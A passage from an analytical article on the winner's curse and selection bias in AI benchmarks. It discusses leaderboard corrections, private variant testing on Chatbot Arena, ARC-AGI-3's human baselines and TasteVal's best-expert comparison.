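| Tau2-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
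| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two leaderboards with only 50 tasks have the largest adjustments, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Telecom and Retail have the same number of tasks and models, yet the adjustment for Retail is twelve times as large. The Telecom leader was well ahead, coming first in 94% of resamples, and its score was close to 100%, which leaves little room for luck. However, the Telecom adjustment rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when Xu and colleagues let tasks about the same kind of problem vary together.

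To check the method on real data, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the adjustments, and the other to score the selected models again, so the winner's luck in the first half didn't carry over. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after. For ranks two to five, the adjustment removed about half of the error.

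These figures are larger than the errors on the full leaderboards would be, because the winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on a whole one. The adjustment reduced the average error on SWE-bench Verified from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, 3.22 of the original 7.83 points remained. On Telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks, which both had a clear leader, the adjustment was too large and increased the average error. This kind of adjustment is therefore most useful when several models are close together at the top.

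### Why ordinary shrinkage corrects too little

Shrinkage, the more familiar way to correct a high score, often assumes that true scores follow a particular distribution. The resampling method doesn't, and it allows any correlation between models on the same task, but it does assume that the tasks are independent draws from one source. The proof also assumes that models are either exactly tied or separated by a fixed gap, which Xu and colleagues present as an idealization.

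They compared several corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score.

| Correction | Average overstatement of the winner | Typical error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller resamples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

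Shrinkage removed only about a fifth of the overstatement, probably because the 173 models differed so widely in ability that reliability was close to 1 and the formula barely changed their scores. Reliability is much lower among the few models near first place. Shrinking those models toward their own mean would change their scores more, but the standard formula isn't valid for a group selected by observed score.

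Even the best method only reduced the typical error from about 2.0 points to 1.55 (last column). It removed most of the systematic overstatement but didn't show whether a particular winner had been lucky.

No method is best in every situation. Berman and colleagues compared corrections for experiments that test several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopt the best one. When the versions were about equally good, estimating the winner's value from data not used to choose it gave the least bias. When one version was much better, the uncorrected score was best. In simulations based on a commercial testing platform, shrinkage had the smallest squared error. Holding back half the data also leads to more wrong choices, because the winner is chosen from only the other half.

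### Publishing the best of several variants

So far, nobody has been trying to benefit from luck. A developer can also create a winner's curse deliberately, by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength π and

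probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published scores are on a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private variants and withhold the disappointing scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. From battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. The later conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place.

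As with any best-of-n result, choosing the highest of several scores favors those raised by chance. The Bradley–Terry calculation treats the chosen score as an ordinary measurement, so the leaderboard overstates the model's skill relative to competitors that had only one attempt.

Singh and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulated family of variants with an average score of 1200. According to their main text, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but according to a summary in the same paper, testing 10 raised it by about 100. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. The simulation therefore shows how the gain grows with the number of variants, but the size of the gain depends on the assumed spread.

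In a real test, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unsurprising. On average, publishing the better of two identical copies would add only about 6 points. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so part of it was probably a real difference in quality.

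### Better variants and luckier ones

LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrarily chosen spread and had nothing to do with the site's actual scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes arrived. It also denied favoring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

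A rough calculation supports the size of LMArena's estimate. If every vote is a coin flip against an opponent of known strength, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points above their average, or about 25 points above it if each model had 1,000 votes.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are selection bias, which fresh votes remove. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also lets the variants differ in true strength, so part of its gain comes from choosing a stronger model. We can separate the two gains with the shrinkage formula. The table assumes 27 variants, a standard error of 10 points for each score, and bell curves for both ability and luck.

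| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead of the best variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ more in real quality, the company gains more from testing them, and a smaller share of the gain is luck. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is reasonable for the part of the gain that reflects real differences. But the comparison between companies can still be unfair, because a company that tests only one variant may have an equally good one that it never discovers. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one in this way.

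The real part of a lead may also be partly specific to the site. A variant that wins because Arena's voters like its style will keep its lead with fresh votes, but it may be no better at other work. Singh and colleagues found signs of this when they trained versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed competitor on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the exam benchmark MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objected that the result can't be applied directly to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

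The boost a variant's score gets from luck shrinks only gradually if the votes used to choose the variant still count. Suppose a variant was chosen after 2,000 votes and the site pools these with later ones. After 2,000 new votes, half of the boost remains, and it takes 18,000 new votes to reduce it to a tenth. Using only votes cast after the choice would remove the boost immediately, but the score would be noisier at first.

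Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting the number of variants per provider, for example to three at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal in its reply, but promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends this to every model first tested anonymously, however many variants there were. Their scores count as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after the public release, though the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, so readers generally can't know how many attempts preceded a score.

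### The best of many random guessers

The same problem arises when researchers try many prompts on one model and report the best result. In the worst case, the model has no relevant ability and the whole gain is luck. The usual baseline for a multiple-choice test is the score that one random guesser would get on average. For the best of t prompts, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) instead proposes the score that the best of t random guessers would get on average.

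The calculation is exact. Let n be the number of items and F(k) the probability that one guesser gets at most k of them right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. The maximum random baseline is the average of k/n under these probabilities:

baseline = (1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

On a test of 100 two-option questions, a random guesser scores 50% on average, while the best of 10 guessers scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

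Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. In most cases they tried 200 different choices of examples and kept the best. Of the 288 results, 255 were better than one random guesser, but only 199 were better than the best of an equal number of random guessers, so 22% of the apparent successes were no better than chance by the stronger standard. In published results from two other teams, the share ranged from 3% to 10%. The models in the main experiment were deliberately weak, and the tests had at most 200 questions, so 22% is not typical of benchmark results.

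Even the stronger baseline is an average that lucky guessers often exceed, so beating it does not prove ability. Yauney and Mimno therefore calculate the probability that the best of several guessers would reach the observed score. A single guesser has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 two-option questions right. For the best of 10 guessers, the chance is 25%. This calculation assumes that the guessers are independent, but different prompts for one model often produce similar answers. The best of 10 prompts therefore usually benefits less from luck than the best of 10 guessers, and the standard may be too strict. Readers can apply it only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 randomly chosen papers on this kind of prompting. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times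 it had used the test questions.

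## ARC-AGI-3: from the second-best human to the median

The winner's curse can also inflate a human baseline. At its launch in March 2026, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 compared AI models with the second-best person on each game level. Three weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, switched to the median person, partly to reduce the effect of luck.

### 135 games without instructions

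The benchmark has 135 puzzle games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for these games, points out that they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Any luck comes from the player's choices, such as which of two unfamiliar objects to try first.

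The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public spent 90 minutes at a testing center in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Developers could revise a game that failed this test.

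The report counts 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants, and a later post gives about 500. The report's total is the most useful because it comes with the numbers of games and attempts.

### Scoring by actions

For each completed level, the score is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0.

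Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. A model that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

At launch, no level score could exceed 100%. The limit is now 115%, but the official documents differ on how it applies. The technical report's formula limits h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 132%, although the report's text says 115%. ARC Prize's documentation limits the level score itself to 1.15, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper about another agent, describes the official scoring program the same way. Under the documentation's rule, a model gets the maximum if it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, while under the report's formula it would need 13% fewer. Either way, a game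 score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the extra credit from a very fast level can only make up for a slow one.

### The dispute over the second-best human

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the claim "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Critics objected that these numbers measured different things, a point also made in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The 100% meant that people had solved every game, while the 0.26% was a squared efficiency relative to the second-lowest human action count on each level. In the critics' example, someone who solves 60% of the levels and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. A model with average human ability would thus appear far below human level.

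The designers replied that their testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks often use experts. Leaving out the best player removed the most extreme result, and even the best first attempts took many more actions than a player would need after learning the rules. The designers meant the square to penalize models that try everything until something works.

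This defense shows that ordinary people could reach the baseline, but not that they typically would, because the second-best rule selected runs that had turned out well.

### An early blind choice

In April 2026, ARC Prize acknowledged the problem and called it a "luck factor". On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information to choose well. Those who chose wrongly could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions.

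Suppose a level has two doors, and equally good players need 20 actions if they pick the left-hand door and 30 if they pick the right-hand one. If ten people choose at random, there is a 99% chance that at least two pick the left-hand door, which makes the second-best count 20. A model that picks the right-hand door then scores (20/30)², or 44%. A player as good as the ten testers would score 72% on average.

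The new baseline is the upper median count among the people who completed the level. With an odd number of players, this is the ordinary median. With an even number, it is the higher of the two middle counts, so with ten players it is the sixth lowest. In the example, the baseline has a 62% chance of being 30 and a 38% chance of being 20. The median no longer favors the lucky players, but chance still affects it.

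### How much the second-best rule inflated the baseline

Most levels have many small sources of luck. As a simple model, suppose that equally skilled players' action counts are log-normal, so the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of players then need between 74% and 135% of the typical count. In the earlier table of best-of-n baselines, the second best of ten is 1.00 standard deviations ahead of the mean. The second-best player therefore uses e^(−0.3), or 74%, of the typical number of actions, and a typical player scores 0.74², or 55%.

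The calculation should use ten people only if all ten finish the level. Anyone who doesn't finish has no action count and so drops out of the human comparison set. The table repeats the calculation for fewer finishers, keeping the spread at 0.3 and assuming the finishers are equally skilled.

| Finishers | Second-best count, relative to typical | Typical player's score at launch | Upper median, relative to typical | Typical player's score now |
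|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 55% | 104% | 108% |
| 5 | 86% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 91% | 84% | 109% | 115% (limit) |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 118% | 100% (limit) | 118% | 115% (limit) |

When only two or three people finish a level, the second-best player is also the upper median, so the new rule doesn't change the baseline. According to the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, this happened in five games on the last level, which has the greatest weight. The inflation was therefore probably largest on early levels, which most people finished and which count least.

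The spread of 0.3 is an assumption. With ten finishers, a typical player would have scored 82% at launch if the spread were 0.1, and 37% if it were 0.5.

### A player made up of several people

ARC Prize chooses the baseline separately for each level, so it can come from one person on level 1 and another on level 2. The technical report gives a good reason for scoring levels separately. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly reflect the long levels. But taking a good result from each level creates a composite player who may be better than anyone in the study.

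Suppose ten equally skilled people complete a game of seven equally long levels, with a spread of 0.3 and independent luck on each level. Good and bad luck partly cancel over a game, so the second-best person's total is only about 12% below the average total, and the best person's is about 18% below. Adding up the second-best result on each level gives a total about 29% below the average. At launch, therefore, ARC-AGI-3 could have compared models with a total that no tester matched, even though each level's baseline was a real person's count.

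Using the median on each level removes nearly all of this advantage, because the composite's total is then close to the average total. The composite still doesn't describe a particular person. If luck is independent across levels, someone of average skill has a 60% chance of matching the upper median of ten on one level but about a 3% chance of matching it on all seven.

The composite player also finishes every level, which most people didn't. In the public games, 145 of 342 human attempts, or 42%, reached the end. Everyone finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 people finished bp35. The baseline on a late level therefore comes from the people who got that far, who were probably better than average, luckier, or both. (METR's time horizons involve a similar selection by success.)

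We can estimate how this would affect an average person's score from the five public games that had exactly ten players, because ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. If we apply the official weights and assume perfect efficiency on every completed level, the ten players' average score would be 100% on r11l, 74% on ar25, 71% on vc33, 46% on ft09 and 44% on ka59. The average over the five games is 67%, which is a ceiling because inefficient play would lower it. After the change to the median, the critic momom2 used the published graphs to estimate average human performance at 40% to 80% (*momom2's Shortform*), which is consistent with this ceiling.

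momom2 also argued that the baseline remains very noisy, which is true for single levels. With ten finishers and a spread of 0.3, the median has a standard error of about 12%, so a model's score on the level could easily be a quarter higher or lower with ten other testers. With five finishers, the standard error is 16%. Most of this noise cancels out over hundreds of levels, unlike the inflation from the second-best rule, which always worked in the same direction.

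### A rise of half a point

ARC Prize reported that its April changes raised scores by only 0.5 percentage points. This increase includes the effects of both the new baseline and the higher limit per level. Model scores were then close to zero (the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%), so the increase is weak evidence of how inflated the old baseline was.

In the log-normal example with ten finishers, the upper median is 1.4 times the second-best count. Using it as the baseline nearly doubles every level score that stays below the limit, but doubling a score of 0.37% adds less than half a percentage point. The same changes have a much larger effect on the score of someone who is as skilled as the testers and completes every level.

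| Scoring rule | Average level score of an equally skilled player |
|---|---|
| Second-best baseline, limit of 100% | 59% |
| Upper median, limit of 100% | 85% |
| Upper median, limit of 115% | 93% |

These averages differ from the typical player's scores in the earlier table because they include lucky and unlucky levels. The last row is still below 100% because good luck can raise a level's score to at most 115%, while bad luck can lower it by much more than 15 points.

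ARC Prize said the half-point increase applied to humans as well as AI, but did not explain how it scored people. An increase that small would be plausible if people's action counts were much closer together than in the example, or if few people finished the levels that count most toward the score.

*Workspace Optimization* compared the published baselines before and after April 14 for the 15 games that ARC Prize republished that day. Their total rose by 11%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions, which would raise a level score below the limit by about 24%. However, ARC Prize had also revised the games. The combined baseline rose by 20% in 11 of the games and fell by 11% in the other four. Switching from the second-best player to the median can't lower a baseline calculated from the same attempts, so the revisions must account for part of the change.

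### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of baseline

Within six months, model scores were no longer close to zero. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, a scaffold that lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves.

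The 99.9% is the highest of six results with different amounts of reasoning, so luck may have raised it slightly. The other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, so any winner's curse should be small. The choice of harness mattered far more, making a difference of 36 points at the maximum reasoning setting.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It probably would also have beaten the second-best human, the baseline before the April change, on average, though on a smaller share of levels. In the log-normal example with ten finishers, the second-best player uses 71% as many actions as the upper median and the best player uses 61%, while Astra averaged 48%. For the second-best player's count to be that low, the spread between players would have to be about 0.65, more than twice the assumed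 value.

The public games allow a more direct comparison. *Tycho* ranked its agent against every human replay of the same game, first by the number of levels completed and then by the number of actions. With Claude Opus 5, the agent matched or beat the best human replay in all 25 games, each of which had 10 to 54 usable replays. The best of so many people is a more demanding baseline than either of ARC Prize's, so a group of testers who happened to be slow can't explain the result. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and developers can study them in advance, which is why ARC Prize excludes them from its official leaderboard.

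The limit on level scores now hides differences between the strongest systems. *Tycho* scored 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, even though Opus 5 needed 14.5% fewer actions. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reached 100% with Opus 5, using a harness that lets the model look back at earlier images of the game. Opus 5 had scored 40.7% with the official harness.

Models also have lucky and unlucky runs on these games. *Workspace Optimization* ran its agent twice with the same settings, and seven games finished in both runs. Their average score changed by only 0.2 points, but the score on r11l rose from 48% to 89% and that on sb26 fell from 94% to 48%.

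### What a direct estimate of luck would need

The spread of 0.3 describes players of equal skill. The spread in the real data also includes differences in skill, so we can't measure luck directly from the replays. That would require the same person to play the same level for the first time twice, which is impossible.

The nearest substitute is to observe the same people in several games. For each person and level, we would take the logarithm of the action count and subtract the average for that level. The covariance between people's results in different games is then the variance of general skill. If the total variance were 0.09 and the covariance were 0.03, general skill would account for one third of the variance, and luck and aptitude for particular games would account for the rest. Researchers could separate those two by giving people more levels of equal difficulty in the same game.

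The public human data don't allow this calculation because, as *Tycho* notes, they contain no stable participant identifiers across games. Nobody outside ARC Prize can tell whether someone who did well in one game also did well in another. The full study would suit this calculation well, since its 486 participants made an average of six attempts each. Releasing anonymous identifiers along with the unsuccessful attempts would make an estimate possible.

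Until then, analysts can compare a player's results on odd and even levels of one game. This would probably overstate skill, because a lucky discovery on the first level helps on every later level and so looks like consistent ability. Players who get stuck would also be missing from the later levels.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to play three public games each while thinking aloud, and collected 144 successful attempts, an average of 2.25 per person. Because the same people played more than one game, the data could give a first rough estimate of how consistent people are. But the data include only successes, and the instructions prioritized detailed explanations over speed, so the amount of luck may differ from that in ARC Prize's study.

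### What "100% human" meant in ARC-AGI-2

The previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, also had a human score of 100%, but it was calculated differently. In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new test grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people and kept a task only if at least two of them solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. The 100% means that every task in the benchmark passed this filter. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, and they solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

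A group can easily reach 100% even when its members individually score far lower. If nine people each have a 53% chance of solving each task, at least two of them will solve it about 99% of the time. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* estimated the 53% figure from the tasks used for the AI leaderboard. On average, 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who tried each task solved it. The post contrasts this with the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1, which was the score of one real person.

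The filter also lets some very hard tasks through by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will. When that happens, an average of 2.3 testers solve it, so the measured solve rate averages 26% when the true rate is 11%. This is regression to the mean again. ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness. A game that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing its two-out-of-ten rule, and a game that fails can be revised and tested again.

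The LessWrong post gives two possible explanations for individuals' low scores. A task may have a single good answer that is hard to find, or it may have several reasonable answers, only one of which counts. ARC Prize has said that some tasks are ambiguous by design and that test-takers get two guesses for this reason. If a task had three equally good answers, even a perfect reasoner with two guesses would succeed only two thirds of the time.

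According to the post, difficulty is the more likely explanation, and later results support this. The post reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which would be very unlikely if most tasks required a lucky guess. But the *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that recent models have trained on many puzzles of this kind. Such a model could have learned which interpretation the designers usually prefer, and would then do well even on ambiguous tasks.

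The incentives may also have lowered the human scores. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by leaving a hard task for an easier one. Some failures may therefore reflect a sensible decision to give up.

The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. Many people should submit the same alternative answer to an ambiguous task, while errors on a hard but clear task should vary more. People who gave up early would have spent little time on the task.

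## TasteVal: models measured against the best of a few experts

ARC Prize moved its baseline from near the top of the human results to the middle, whereas *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) uses the top result. *TasteVal* tests how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and compares them with the best expert attempt at each task. On average, only three experts attempted each task.

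### Eight tasks and 24 experts

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The test-taker only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. Every person and model works with the same Coder, so programming skill should hardly affect the score. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

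Each task had at least two experts with related research experience. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Each expert made one attempt, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The 20 models made six runs per task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. In their example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model is weaker, its full 40 hours go into the denominator, so an expert who reached the model's final score in 10 hours would give it a multiplier of 10/40,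 or 0.25.

A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its six runs of each task and then over the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead in final scores, regardless of computing time, was smaller. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

### A maximum against a mean

Averaging a model's six runs partly cancels its good and bad luck, while taking the best of three experts tends to select one who was lucky. The expected best of three is 0.85 standard deviations above the expert mean, as shown in the earlier table of best-of-n baselines. If luck accounted for half the variance between attempts, 0.42 standard deviations of that lead would not repeat on a new attempt.

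A model can therefore fall short of the baseline even if it would probably beat the top expert's next attempt. If a model's runs were indistinguishable from expert attempts, a single run would beat the best of two experts one time in three and the best of three experts one time in four. The baseline is thus stricter on tasks that more experts attempted.

This asymmetry puts the models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why Opus 5.5 came out ahead. It matters more for models just below the baseline. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the logarithm of experts' efficiency follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of attempts then have between 61% and 165% of the typical efficiency. The table converts four published multipliers, assuming three experts per task and a reliability of 0.5.

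| Model | Against the best expert attempt (published) | Against a second attempt by the same expert | Against a typical expert attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.51 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, Opus 4.8 is behind the best expert but ahead of the typical one. Its published interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78, so its position relative to the experts was already uncertain.

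Luck in the expert baseline has little effect on comparisons between models or on the growth rate, because a lucky expert lowers every model's multiplier on that task by a similar factor. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. At that rate, switching from the best expert to the typical one in the table is equivalent to a little under two months of progress.

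The winner's curse slightly biases Opus 5.5's result in the other direction, because its multiplier was the highest of 20 models. Its interval overlaps those of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0, but we can't judge the models' order from overlap alone, because they were tested on the same tasks and their errors are highly correlated.

### What the error bars leave out

The technical appendix describes the expert baseline a little differently from the main text. For each score, the reference is the shortest computing time any expert needed to reach it. Suppose expert A reaches 0.6 after 5 hours and finishes with 0.7, while expert B reaches 0.6 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.0. Expert B made the best attempt, but a model that finishes with 0.6 after 40 hours is compared with A's 5 hours and gets 0.125, not the 0.5 it would get against B. Like the composite player in ARC-AGI-3, this reference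 can be better than any real person.

Jaffe and Sherburn place recent models on the human scale indirectly. They score them against the best runs of Opus 5.0, then convert the result using other models that they can measure against both those runs and the best expert attempts. Luck in the Opus 5.0 runs should largely cancel, because it lowers the recent models' scores and raises the conversion factor, but luck in the expert attempts does not.

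Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and then the model runs within each task. They kept the expert reference fixed, so no resample shows how the baseline would have changed with other experts or another attempt by the same ones. Resampling the tasks still captures some of this uncertainty, because each task had its own experts and a lucky attempt by an expert makes the models look worse on that task only. Choosing the maximum, however, inflates the baseline on every task. Resampling tasks can't detect a bias they all share, so the interval from 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't allow for it.

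Resampling the experts as well would not fully solve the problem. With three experts, the best one appears in 70% of resamples, and in the rest the baseline falls. The baseline can never rise above the observed maximum, even though the best of three new experts might score higher.

### One attempt per expert

The reliability of 0.5 is an assumption, because the design provides no way to estimate the real figure. As with models that attempt each item only once, three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 may differ in ability, or they may be equally good and rank in a different order on the next attempt. Tango could calculate the luck variance in baseball from the coin-flip formula, but no such formula exists for the result of a 40-hour research project.

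Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of the noise in a side study of whether models can predict experimental results. They took 24 experiments, six from each of four tasks, and repeated the training and scoring of each one nine times with new random seeds. They expressed prediction errors as a fraction of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting the true average result of every experiment would still give an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.61 for guessing that the next score would equal the last one. Chance therefore has a considerable effect on training and scoring, even though the tasks were designed for low-noise scoring.

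The 0.21 is a lower bound even for a single experiment, because it omits noise from the Coder, which can implement the same description in different but equally correct ways. It also omits luck in the experts' own decisions, which may be the largest source of chance and can't be measured by repeating individual experiments. An expert who happens to try a good idea in the first few hours has more time to build on it than one who finds it near the end.

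The experts' transcripts contain some evidence of skill. In those that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeated training runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An expert who checks for this variation once will probably do so again, so at least part of the top experts' lead should repeat. But Jaffe and Sherburn had identified the strongest runs by their results, and they don't report how often weaker experts took the same precaution.

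### Reasons for using the best attempt

A best-of-n baseline makes sense for testing whether models can match expert capability. A weak attempt may come from someone who lost interest or whose experience didn't fit the task, and averaging it in would set the baseline too low. An employer can also pay several experts to do the same job and use the best result.

Lack of effort probably mattered little in TasteVal. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and the instructions required everyone to use the full computing budget. A poor fit between expert and problem is harder to rule out, since even an experienced researcher may know little about a particular problem.

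*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, gives another reason for using the best human submission. People's work varies a lot in quality, while a model tested under fixed conditions gives more reproducible results. This variation justifies collecting more human attempts, but it also inflates the maximum. If the spread between people doubles, so does the expected lead of the best person over the average. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* has at least two people per task and describes its baseline as the level of the best junior worker. That description is accurate, but readers could mistake it for the level of a typical junior worker.

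Researchers can also screen out experts who are a poor fit before seeing any scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests skills relevant to biosecurity, recruited biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience and had done both laboratory work and programming, and it checked their resumes. It compared the experts' mean score with the models' mean over ten runs, so neither side benefited from selecting lucky results. A rule that excludes attempts with too few hours of work would also avoid selecting for luck if the researchers set it in advance.

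The right group of people also depends on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because it aims to describe the full range of human ability. The best of three specialists would not show that range, but judging expertise in AI research requires specialists rather than a representative sample.

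### Giving the models many attempts

Some researchers have done the opposite and kept the best of many model runs. An early example is RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher...* that METR's researchers expected the scores of models such as o1-preview to level off as the number of attempts grew, but the scores kept rising. A single attempt usually stopped improving after a while, but the models could see their scores as they worked, so a program could run many short attempts and submit the best one.

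As with pass@k, the gain from more attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize a good solution, and each further improvement takes more attempts than the last. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. joelbkr likewise expects returns somewhat worse than logarithmic.

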